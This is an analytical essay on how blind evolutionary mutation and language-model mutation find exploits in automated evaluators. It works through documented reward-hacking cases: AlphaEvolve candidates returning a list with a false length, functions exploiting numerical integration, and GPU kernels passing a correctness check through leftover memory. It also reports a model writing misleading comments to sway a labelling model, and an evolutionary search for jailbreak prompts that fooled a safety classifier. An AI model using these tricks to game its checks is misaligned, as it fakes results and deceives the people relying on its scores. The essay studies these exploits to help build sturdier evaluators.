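Feldt's evaluator also gave partial credit, as evaluators for blind search generally must. According to *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), a program that let the aircraft run too far received 80% of the maximum penalty, plus up to 20% more depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving. A near miss therefore scored better than no attempt. The evaluator also added up the penalties from all 25 landings, so a program that overflowed the force calculation on just one landing could already have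 an advantage, and its descendants could gain more by overflowing on others.

Evolution can reach a complex function without being rewarded at every step. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how small self-copying programs evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal, the hardest logical function in the experiment. About half of the populations succeeded, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Several lineages went through harmful mutations first, and in two cases a mutation halved the program's fitness before a later one completed the function. A strict (1+1) loop would have discarded those programs, but a large population can keep a poor candidate long enough for another mutation to make it useful. The ability was legitimate, but an exploit could also evolve by way of harmful mutations.

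Blind mutation is also more likely to find outcomes that take up more of the search space. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drove towards a light. In the textbook solution, the robot steers gently left and right, which requires a delicate balance between the connections. Many of the evolved robots spun towards the light instead. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large part of the search space produced spinning and only a tiny part produced the textbook solution. Spinning worked and was more robust than the textbook method, but the same reasoning applies to exploits. For example, there are many more ways to build something that falls over than something that walks.

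A blind operator doesn't avoid solutions that a designer would dismiss without thinking. An optical engineer would not consider a 20-metre lens, and for the same reason might not think to penalise one. Sims's mutation operator changed numbers roughly in proportion to their current size. With an operator like that, ten doublings would turn a 2-centimetre lens into a 20-metre one. The operator would produce the last doubling about as readily as the first, so if the score kept rising, only the evaluator could stop the lens from growing.

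### Anecdotes as evidence

These accounts are better evidence than most anecdotes because they come from the people who did the experiments, and some have independent support. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, for example, Sims offers a video of outtakes in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Still, details can change over twenty years. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, place the braking system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's papers from 1998 and 1999 place it on a runway. That mistake is harmless, but a similar one about how an exploit worked would be hard to detect.

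The bigger problem is that nobody counted the runs without an exploit. Estimating how often blind mutation games an evaluator requires dividing the number of runs with an exploit by the number of all runs. The collection gives some examples of exploits but no total number of runs, so it would look the same whether one run in three had produced an exploit or one in three thousand. Words such as "occasionally", for Krčah's towers, and "consistently", for the wall-climbing robots, are about as close as it comes to a rate.

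Two selection effects bias the evidence in opposite directions. The organisers picked a "greatest hits" collection, which favours the most surprising cases. But Lehman and colleagues note that researchers normally publish only their final, successful experiments. Someone who finds an exploit fixes the evaluator, reruns the search and leaves the episode out of the paper, so exploits look rarer in the ordinary literature than they are. Nobody can say which effect is larger. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of practitioners, though a survey about surprise would still rely on self-reports.

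They also judge that a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. They have the experience to make that judgement, but it concerns only the share of surprises that come from this mismatch. A researcher could still run hundreds of searches without being surprised.

The collection is much stronger evidence of what is possible, because one reliable case is enough to establish that. It shows that a mutation operator can produce an ingenious exploit without understanding the evaluator, so the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's exploits is not enough by itself to show that they needed a language model.

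The collection also includes only exploits that somebody noticed. Apart from some digital organisms that behaved differently when tested, most are obvious to anyone who looks at the candidate, such as a robot that climbs a wall or a sorting program that returns nothing. People noticed others because the score was too good to believe. An exploit that added 3% to the score of a plausible-looking design would probably have been published as an improvement.

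## Exploits found by language-model mutation

Most of the documented exploits from language-model mutation come from searching for mathematical objects and making code run faster. In digital evolution, a candidate was usually a creature, a controller or a small program inside a simulator. In these tasks it is an ordinary program, often written in the same language as the evaluator, and it may pass its result directly to the evaluator. It can therefore game the score by changing what the evaluator's own instructions do, which Sims's creatures could not do.

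### A list with a false length

The clearest example is the redefined list from the AlphaEvolve study. Bäuerle and colleagues don't give the task or show the code, but such a trick takes only a few lines of Python code. A programmer can define a type that inherits everything from Python's built-in list, then replace the type's `__len__` method, which Python runs whenever other code calls `len()` to get the list's length.

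Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible in a square with no two closer than some minimum distance. The evaluator goes through the list of points, checks the distance between every pair, and uses the length of the list as the score. A candidate returns three well-separated points in a list whose `__len__` always gives 1,000. A loop over this list visits only the three real points, so every distance check passes, and the evaluator records a score of 1,000 without any change to its code.

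Before the study, in-house experts had seen AlphaEvolve candidates get high scores by returning an unexpected type of object. For example, Python allows an object to define its own "greater than" comparison, so a candidate could return an object that counts as greater than any number the evaluator compares it with. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), a paper from the study, describes a more careful evaluator. The program proposes the centres of some circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed outputs before calculating the radius used as the score. The evaluator can also subtract a small penalty for numerical instability.

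One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Such remarks are hard to turn into a rate. Bäuerle and colleagues logged all of the roughly 2,300 experiments but don't report how many produced an exploit.

The evaluators may also have been unusually easy to game. Participants typically typed a short description of their problem, from which an AI assistant drafted the evaluation function. Some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code, so they may have struggled to spot mistakes in the draft. A second assistant checked each design against a list of known reward hacks and caught many common ones before the run began, but others emerged during the search.

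Bäuerle and colleagues attribute such ingenuity to the use of a language model to write the mutations, and the redefined list fits that explanation. But blind mutation might also have gamed many of these evaluators. The study had no random-mutation arm, so it cannot separate the effect of the mutation operator from the effect of weak evaluators.

### Errors in numerical checks

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". They trace some of it to unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up, and some to "leaky" verifiers (evaluators with gaps). A typical gap is checking a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere.

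Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at each of those points and negative everywhere in between, so it passes the check despite breaking the rule.

The first problem the team attempted produced exploits of a similar kind. It asks for a function f that keeps a large overlap with a shifted copy of itself, and the score to maximise is

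min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that no function can score above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. Every time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the evaluator's numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

They don't say which method the evaluator used, but a simple one shows how this can happen. If an evaluator samples a function at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, each sampled value stands for a strip 0.01 wide. A spike 0.0001 wide that sits on a sample point counts for 100 times its true area, while a spike between two sample points counts for nothing. A function scores higher if its spikes inflate the numerator or go uncounted in the denominator.

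These exploits were easy to recognise because any score above the proven limit of 0.411 had to be false, but a false score of 0.38 would have looked like a new record.

Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width if they tried the problem again. This should remove the integration error, because the integrals of such a function are finite sums. The function's overlap with its shifted copy also changes linearly as the shift moves between multiples of the step width. If the step width divides 1 exactly, the evaluator can therefore find the true minimum by checking only those multiples.

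Rounding creates similar gaps. Standard floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer that starts with 10¹⁷, subtracts 1 and then subtracts 10¹⁷ gets 0 instead of −1, and a negative number can pass as zero. For one problem, which depends on where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast floating-point evaluator that allowed such errors with a slower one that used exact fractions. They don't report an exploit for this problem.

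They also searched for ways to make as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one without overlapping. They accepted an arrangement only if the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough to prove that an arrangement with no overlap exists. This is a good way to deal with rounding because the final result doesn't depend on the evaluator's arithmetic. With AlphaEvolve, they raised the best known number of spheres in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

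#### A blind search inside the candidate

Some of the exploits AlphaEvolve finds may come from blind search rather than from the language model. In the set-up that Georgiev and colleagues used for most of their later searches, the model writes a program that searches for a mathematical object within a time limit, for example 100 seconds, instead of writing the object directly. That program can try millions of objects against the scoring function.

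A program written by a language model may itself make random changes and keep those that raise the score. If the scoring function has a numerical flaw, this inner search can find and exploit it by chance, just as Sims's swimmers evolved to exploit the errors of the Euler method. The model only needs to have written a good search program and may know nothing about the flaw, so a numerical exploit found this way is weak evidence that the model understood the evaluator.

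However, the model can sometimes read the evaluator's code closely. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the scoring code for a classic puzzle about how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The code included a small tolerance for rounding errors. The model named this tolerance in its written reasoning and kept the stack's balance point twice that distance inside the edge. Here, reading the code closely helped the model stay within the rules, but it could also help the model find an exploit.

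### GPU kernels that skip the work

The best-known case outside mathematics involves the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system is designed to speed up *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and has a language model translate it into a working kernel. In each round of the search, a group of models writes four new versions. Their prompt contains up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and measurements of how the code ran. The evaluator compares each new kernel's output with PyTorch's. If the two agree closely enough, the kernel's score is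 how many times faster it runs.

Sakana AI advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times for its AI CUDA Engineer, but outside analysts could not reproduce the results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". In their revised report, Lange and colleagues change this to "a small percentage of cases" and credit the Twitter user @main_horse with helping to find the problem. They then made the evaluator more robust.

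Even a small percentage of fake kernels can badly distort the results, because a kernel that skips its work is likely to be the fastest. Suppose 2% of the kernels that pass the check are fake, and the search keeps the fastest of 40 passing kernels for each task. The chance that at least one of the 40 is fake is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the winning kernels could be fake.

Lange and colleagues don't explain how the memory exploit worked. It may have resembled one described in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the set of 250 tasks that Sakana AI had used. In that exploit, the kernel does nothing. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version, whose answer can remain in GPU memory after the program releases the space. The candidate program then allocates memory for its own output, gets the same block, and returns it unchanged. Because the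 block still holds the correct answer, the evaluator passes the kernel.

The Stanford lab also lists two ways of avoiding the task without interfering with the correctness check. Some candidates call a ready-made library function instead of implementing a new kernel. Others contain a new kernel but never run it, and produce the answer with a simpler method.

#### How much of the speedup was false

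Sakana AI researchers later re-examined the benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they removed the tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some individual kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

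One of the compromised tasks applies a convolution (a standard neural-network operation), rescales the results in groups so that each group averages zero, and then takes the average. With the network's usual starting settings, the answer is zero for every input, so a kernel can skip all three steps and return zero. Such a kernel would fail once training had changed those settings. In other tasks, all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros would pass any evaluator that tolerates errors of 0.01.

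The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 probably overstates the effect of exploits, because Lange and colleagues also removed tasks in which the PyTorch version was wasteful. Ten of the 19 tasks they flagged in the simplest group had only this problem. One of the ten multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, general matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, but scaling each row takes only a million. A kernel that scales the rows gives the right answer for every diagonal matrix. The speedup is little evidence of skill at low-level programming, but it is a real improvement, not an exploit.

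Lange and colleagues' new benchmark varies the input sizes and the network's starting settings. They also use language models to screen kernels for mistakes before testing them on a GPU. The screen for numerical errors was right 73% of the time on a set of 30 kernels, half of them faulty. It is useful for saving GPU time by discarding bad code, but it isn't reliable enough to replace a proper test.

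### What AlphaEvolve's developers warn about

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated guide for AlphaEvolve users, describes three risks. The first is that when the score is a weighted sum of several parts, the search may raise one part and neglect the others. Google Cloud suggests lowering the weight of the part being raised, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

The second risk is that the search may favor candidates that break a rule despite the penalty. If a violation adds 10 to the main score and incurs a penalty of 3, it still raises the total by 7. The user would have to raise the penalty above 10 for the violation to lower the total. Neither risk depends on a language model, since blind mutation would optimize the same badly weighted score.

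The third is a flaw in the evaluation function, such as leaked test data or a floating-point edge case. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives a value called "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. An evaluator that rejects a candidate only if its error is greater than some limit would therefore accept a candidate whose error is "not a number". Blind mutation could easily find this flaw too, much as Feldt's braking programs triggered an overflow.

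Some of the advice makes sense only for a mutation operator that can read. Google Cloud suggests telling the model that solutions which break a rule are invalid regardless of their score, and keeping the scoring code in a file the model isn't shown. Neither measure would affect a random tree edit. Other suggestions work for any operator, such as looking for programs that finish suspiciously fast and validating the winners on held-out data.

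The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a candidate cannot score well by luck. But a test that never changes is easier to memorise. In the food experiment with the evolved networks, a fixed order made the exploit possible. The held-out data is therefore especially important when the seeds are fixed.

One recommended check rejects any program that uses certain Python features, such as `inspect` (which can examine other code as it runs), `setattr` (which can change other objects) and `exec` (which runs text as code). Google's developers evidently expect some candidates to tamper with the evaluator from the inside, although the guide doesn't describe any cases.

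This check would probably miss the list with a false length, because it needs none of the listed features. The evaluator could catch it by accepting only Python's built-in list type and not its subclasses.

### Old and new exploits compared

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of flaw they used.

| Flaw | Blind mutation | Language-model mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Sims's swimmers gained free energy from the Euler method; Feldt's braking programs overflowed the force calculation | AlphaEvolve's irregular functions exploited numerical integration |
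| Work left undone | A sorting program returned an empty list; other programs slept forever | GPU kernels left out operations or never ran the code the task asked for |
| Interference with the scoring | A program deleted the files of correct answers; a tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponents | A list had a false length; the AI CUDA Engineer's memory exploit avoided the correctness check |
| Recognition of the test | Networks alternated between eating and not eating because the test always alternated the food | GPU kernels contained answers or shortcuts for particular input patterns |

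The categories overlap. For example, a kernel that does nothing leaves its work undone, and it passes only because the correctness check reads old memory. "Recognition" here means only that a candidate relies on some peculiarity of the test. Neither the networks in the food experiment nor a kernel with a stored answer needs to represent that it is being tested.

All four types of flaw occur under both operators, so a flaw's type doesn't show which operator found it. The individual exploits differ much more in the programming-language knowledge they require.

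To fake a list's length, a program must define a type that inherits from the built-in list, give it a method with exactly the right name, and return an object of that type. Completing only some of these steps brings no reward, because a new list type without the method behaves like an ordinary list, and a misspelled method name has no effect on the length. Selection would therefore have no partial success to build on. Blind mutation could assemble the exploit only if its building blocks included all the necessary pieces and they came together by chance. The same is true of an object with its own definition of "greater than".

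Replacing a GPU kernel with a library function also takes some knowledge, because the program must call the right function with the right inputs. But a blind operator might manage this if its vocabulary already included the function's name.

How technical a flaw looks is a poor guide to how much the operator had to know to exploit it. The kernel that does nothing looks at least as sophisticated as the false list, since it depends on how a GPU reuses memory. But a blind operator could produce it with a single deletion, by removing the line that runs the kernel and leaving the line that reserves space for its output. Neither the operator nor the program would need to represent why the evaluator passes the result.

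## Which exploits each kind of mutation can reach

Selection can only keep what a mutation operator proposes. An operator's *reach* is the set of programs it produces with non-negligible probability, and the search will miss any exploit outside that set, however flawed the evaluator is. Siper and colleagues similarly write that each pairing of an operator with a program representation has its own "practical reachability distribution".

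Whether a probability is negligible depends on the search's budget. A program that turns up once in a million proposals is out of reach for a search that makes 200 proposals but well within reach for one that makes ten million. Few programs are strictly impossible for either kind of mutation, but the two kinds assign them different probabilities. Random subtree mutation sometimes replaces the whole tree, so it can produce any program that its generator can grow, and a language model that samples its output gives nearly every string at least a tiny probability.

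Knowledge of code can narrow an operator's reach because probabilities must add up to one, so making some children more likely makes others less likely. Suppose a parent has 1,000 possible children and a blind operator is equally likely to produce each. A language model puts 99% of its probability on the 20 that look like sensible code. Each of the 20 becomes about 50 times as likely as under the blind operator, and each of the other 980 becomes about 1/98 as likely. This makes an exploit among the 20 much easier to find and one among the 980 much harder.

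The bug-repair test in *Evolution through Large Models* shows the benefit of this concentration. As Lehman and colleagues misnamed more variables in a short program, the chance that one random mutation would repair it fell exponentially. The language model's success rate dropped only when they added a fifth bug, an arithmetic error.

### Mutation chains without selection

In a normal search, it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing comes from the mutation operator and how much from selection, so Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. Their programs steer an agent around a grid, using a small language with conditionals, loops, sensors and four actions (move forward, turn left, turn right, do nothing). At each step, a language model received the current program and an instruction to change it, but no goal or score. Any valid answer became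 the next program in the chain, and each chain ran for 300 steps.

They counted the distinct programs in each chain and also the distinct structures. A program's structure is what remains when its sensors, directions and actions are replaced with blanks. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the left, turn right, otherwise do nothing".

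The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains of random subtree mutation from the same starting programs, limiting tree depth so that ever-larger programs could not inflate the count. The random chains each visited about 270 distinct programs and 143 structures. The median language-model chain visited about 10 structures, and 87% of these chains visited fewer than 20. Most language-model chains found little new after 50 to 100 steps, and some ended up alternating between two programs.

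Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium-sized starting program. The table gives the averages, with the random chains for comparison.

| Operator | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
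| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The exploratory instruction matched random mutation, so the narrowing is not inevitable. But the effect of an instruction is hard to predict from its wording. Five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each produced four programs from the smallest starting program, while "minor but meaningful" produced 41. One of those five produced 221 programs from the largest starting program, but these had only five different structures. The larger program gave the model more details to vary, but the model hardly ever changed the program's structure.

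The choice of model mattered at least as much. When seven models were tested with the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, well above the random baseline. GPT-5 Mini kept exploring under instructions that had led Gemini to repeat itself. Gemini also explored more with reasoning than without.

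Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, which is weak evidence for ranking models. For example, in the main experiment, a single chain with the exploratory instruction visited 162 programs from the medium-sized start, while the average over 30 repeats was 269. But the gap between 6 programs and 301 is too wide to be due to chance. A narrow reach was common among these models, but it is not a fixed property of language-model mutation. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026.

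#### Few structures can still include an exploit

Gurkan and colleagues had no evaluator, so they did not measure exploits. The number of structures may not indicate how many exploits an operator could reach. Suppose an evaluator for the grid agent only deducts a point each time the agent steps on a hazard. The program "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" will lose points. Changing "move forward" to "turn right" makes the agent turn on the spot and get a perfect score. This change keeps the same structure, so even a chain stuck in one structure could reach the exploit.

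The number of structures can also overstate the variety in behavior. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise turn left" has a different structure from "turn left" but does the same thing. Some of the 143 structures in a random chain presumably differ only in this way.

The language is also tiny, and models are trained on far more Python than programs for this grid. In Python, their mutations may follow familiar patterns more strongly, or they may be more varied. The experiment doesn't include prompts like AlphaEvolve's, which contain a task, several earlier programs and their scores.

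### Blind and informed edits to working programs

Two studies compare the operators on more realistic tasks. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-3.5 with two blind operators on JCodec, a Java project, using 1,000 edits of each type. One blind operator inserted statements such as "return" at random places, and the other copied, deleted, replaced or swapped existing statements. With the better of two workable prompts, GPT-3.5 produced 292 edits that passed the project's tests, compared with 166 for random insertion.

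Most of that advantage came from duplicate edits. Without them, the model had 154 passing edits and random insertion had 161. The model was more reliable, but it didn't reach more distinct working programs.

Brownlee and colleagues also used each operator in a search for faster code. GPT-3.5 found 164 edits that saved time, while random statement changes found only 71. But the largest saving, 508 milliseconds, came from a random statement change, and GPT-3.5's best was 395. This fits the idea that blind mutation reaches a wider range of edits but wastes more proposals, though a single result on one project could be luck, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The edit that saved the most time might even be an exploit, since deleting work the tests don't check would count as a speedup, and Brownlee and colleagues don't describe that edit.

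*ELMER*, the study of evolved trading rules, compares a specially trained language model with a hand-designed operator that edits syntax trees. Siper and colleagues ran 36 searches of 1,000 evaluations with each operator and scored the rules by Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to how much it fluctuates. The language model's searches improved faster, and its edits did less damage: 9% of its valid children lost more than one point of Sharpe ratio, against 14% for the tree operator. Among edits that changed behaviour by a similar amount, the language model's also preserved more of the parent's score.

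Training also let the user adjust how much the model changed a rule. When Siper and colleagues asked for a weak mutation, 86% of the edits changed a numerical parameter, compared with fewer than 1% when they asked for a strong one. Most of the strong edits replaced indicators, reversed comparisons or rewrote larger parts of the rule.

*ELMER* also scores both operators' rules on later market data that played no part in the search. The language model's best rules averaged 1.44 on the data that guided selection and 0.45 on the later data. The blind tree operator's averaged 1.19 and 0.35, so each operator kept about 30% of its score. Markets change over time, so not all of the drop is overfitting, but there is no sign in these figures that the language model's gains were less genuine than the tree operator's.

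### Reach in searches with selection

Selection might lead a language model beyond the programs it usually writes, because an unusual program that scores well can survive to become a parent. It might also narrow the search further. Gurkan and colleagues leave the question open.

The 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded in EvoTrace contain a lot of repetition, even with selection. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. This share rose over time in 118 of the runs, and a deleted line typically came back after five iterations. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

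The 30% includes trivial lines such as comments, and there was no blind operator for comparison. A random token-by-token operator would almost never rebuild a whole deleted line, so the repetition probably comes from the language model or its prompt. The prompt may cause much of it, since these systems often show the model earlier programs, which can still contain the deleted lines.

Another experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that a model's ideas vary less than its programs do. They took 36 prompts that had each led to a new record in a run and sent each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score.

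Despite the repetition, these searches still exploited flaws in their evaluators. On one contest problem, three of the four systems raised their public scores but lost points on the private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system. A search that makes only a narrow range of edits can still overfit, because small changes to a program's numbers can be enough, and tuning numbers was the most common kind of edit in the collection.

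Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found a similar narrowing across 15 models and eight tasks. The most successful models made frequent small improvements within an increasingly small region, and the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final score. This way of searching helps if the region contains a real solution, but it would also refine an exploit if the region contains one.

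#### How often one exploit appeared

The scheduling benchmark that accepts partial schedules gives a rough idea of how likely an exploit must be to matter. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited the best program from each of 120 runs with GPT-5 mini. Three were exploits, including one that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and scored five times the baseline. Each run lasted 200 iterations. If an exploit was equally likely to appear at every iteration and always won once it appeared, its chance per iteration was about 1 in 8,000.

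An exploit that rare will be missing from most runs, but someone who keeps the best program from many runs will probably end up with it. Once the exploit appears in a run, selection multiplies it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it.

Oved and colleagues audited 118 winners from runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none used the exploit. This is only weak evidence that the exploit was harder for Gemini to reach, because three exploits placed at random among the 238 runs would all land in the GPT-5 mini group about 13% of the time. On a different task, planning data transfers, Gemini's runs did produce three winners that understated their costs.

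### Strange and familiar exploits

Blind mutation may find stranger exploits than language models do, such as the 20-metre lens, which no programmer would propose. Gurkan and colleagues' results give some support to this, since most of their language-model chains kept returning to a few standard forms. Many of the exploits from language-model mutation are also shortcuts that any programmer would recognise, such as the partial schedule and the program in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* that did nothing and was accepted by the evaluator.

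But blind mutation also finds plain exploits, such as returning an empty list or falling over, which are easy to reach with almost any operator. And a language model can combine familiar pieces in a way that nobody expected. The list with a false length that Bäuerle and colleagues report is a strange answer to a mathematical problem, even though every part of it is ordinary Python.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects further cases that don't fit the inference. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments to its code that claimed the puzzle required skills it didn't, and the second copied those skills into its labels. A blind operator would have almost no chance of writing such a comment. In another case, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would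 make a chatbot give unsafe answers. Mutation and selection led the search to text so unlike anything in the training data that the classifier scoring the answers labelled safe ones as unsafe.

Prior knowledge can also lead a search towards or away from the same sort of flaw. Dharna and colleagues describe two game-playing agents that learned by trial and error instead of by evolution. An agent trained on a wide range of human Minecraft play learned a glitch that earned the reward for crafting an item without crafting it, but a version trained only on the opening minutes, when people craft basic tools properly, did not learn it. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent rewarded partly on a language model's assessment of progress found an exploit that earlier algorithms had missed. It learned to eat a hallucinogenic mould, which made monsters change appearance at random, and it got credit for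 finding a character called the Oracle when one of them looked like it.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) shift exploits from low-level quirks towards meanings and learned judgements. That may be true, but the evaluators changed as well, and each kind allows different exploits. The physics simulators used in digital evolution, such as the one in which Sims's creatures swam, allowed strange physical exploits. Python scripts allow exploits specific to Python, and a comment can fool a language model that reads code.

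Blind mutation and language models can both find simple exploits. The evidence suggests that blind mutation more readily finds those that depend on an absurd number or an arrangement no programmer would write, while language models more readily find those that need several meaningful parts to fit together.

Developers are also trying to widen the range of programs that language models propose, which could weaken even this distinction. The system in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) uses several models and three kinds of mutation: targeted edits, full rewrites and combinations of two programs. It also compares each new program with existing ones, and if their similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. A filter like this could stop 69 near-copies of an exploit from filling the population. It would be less likely to stop the original exploit,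 because a program that skips most of its task can look very different from its parent.

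## Which kind of mutation finds exploits sooner

Even when both kinds of mutation can reach an exploit, one may take much longer to find it. How much longer depends on what one counts. The length of a search can mean its evaluations, proposals, tokens, money or hours, and an operator that is ahead in one unit can be far behind in another. (Tokens here are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, which its provider charges for.)

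Different units give different answers because blind operators and language models need such different amounts of time and money to propose a program. A blind operator makes a child almost instantly, so nearly all the time and money goes to evaluating it. A language model can take a minute and several cents to write a program before evaluation starts.

### An exploit that takes three edits

A hypothetical program can be edited in 800 ways, and a blind operator is equally likely to make each edit. An exploit needs three particular edits, in any order. A language model that has learned the exploit can write all three at once, but it does so only once in 1,000 tries.

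If the edits gain nothing until all three are in place, selection can't help, and all three have to appear in the same child. If the blind operator makes three random edits per child, it has a 1/800³ chance of drawing the right three in one particular order. There are six possible orders, so the chance per child is 6/512,000,000, and the search needs about 85 million evaluations on average.

If each edit raises the score on its own, selection can keep the edits one at a time. Any of the three can come first, so the first takes 800/3 ≈ 267 evaluations. The second takes 800/2 = 400 and the last takes 800, for a total of 1,467. The search therefore finds the exploit about 58,000 times sooner than when the edits raise the score only if all three are present. In an intermediate case, where one particular edit raises the score by itself and the other two do so only as a pair, the total is 800 +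 800²/2, or about 321,000.

Converting these figures into hours requires an estimate of how long the model takes to write a proposal. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the ShinkaEvolve system for 500 to 800 generations per problem, which took about ten hours and cost $20 per problem. Each generation therefore took about 45 to 72 seconds and cost 2.5 to 4 cents, so the table uses an estimate of one minute per proposal. For tokens, it uses an estimate of 23,000 per proposal, the average that Oved and colleagues measured for OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

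| | Blind, edits pay only together | Blind, every edit pays | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of evaluations | 85.3 million | 1,467 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation time at 1 millisecond each | 23.7 hours | 1.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Tokens | none | none | 23 million |
| Total time, including writing | 23.7 hours | 1.5 seconds | 16.7 hours |
| Total time if an evaluation takes 8 minutes | 1,300 years | 8 days | 6 days |

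Language-model mutation finds the exploit in fewer evaluations than blind mutation in both comparisons. With a fast evaluator, however, it takes much longer when each edit raises the score on its own, and it is only about 30% quicker when the edits raise the score only in combination. A hundred processors would cut the blind search from a day to 14 minutes. The model's proposals can also be generated in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the token cost.

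In general, if an evaluation takes time e and the model takes time w to write a proposal, blind search finishes first when

N_blind × e < N_model × (w + e),

where each N is the number of proposals needed. With w at one minute, blind search wins the harder race only if an evaluation takes less than about 0.7 milliseconds. When every edit pays, it wins unless an evaluation takes more than about two minutes.

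Real evaluators fall on both sides of these limits. Feldt's braking simulator evaluated about 37 programs a second, so 85 million evaluations would have taken 27 days. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, where each candidate was tested inside a working language model, one run took about 8.5 minutes per iteration. At that speed, blind search for a three-edit exploit would be impractical unless the score rewarded the intermediate edits.

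The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts of money. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) paid between $1.05 and $9.77 per million tokens, depending on the model and how they used it. At those prices, the 23 million tokens would cost between $24 and $225.

The model's chance of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. For a flaw found in only one script, the chance might be 1 in 100,000, and the model would need about ten weeks of writing time. These figures are averages, and single runs vary widely. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the model has not proposed the exploit after 1,000 tries in 37% of runs, and after 3,000 tries in 5%, so one discovery's date is weak evidence of the underlying rate.

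### Repairing several bugs in one step

The 2022 bug-repair experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* resembles the harder case, although it measured repairs, not exploits. Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in a short Python function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The first four bugs each misnamed one variable, such as writing c1 for b1, and the fifth changed the divisor from two to three. Each operator got many independent tries. Each try was a single mutation that either passed the tests or failed, so selection could not keep a partial repair.

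The exponential fall in random mutation's success rate is what we would expect from the calculation with 800³. The language model that made all five repairs had only 300 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The pattern was similar on a second task, where the bugs changed one or two plus signs in a quadratic formula to minus signs. Adding the second bug lowered random mutation's success rate but did not affect the model's.

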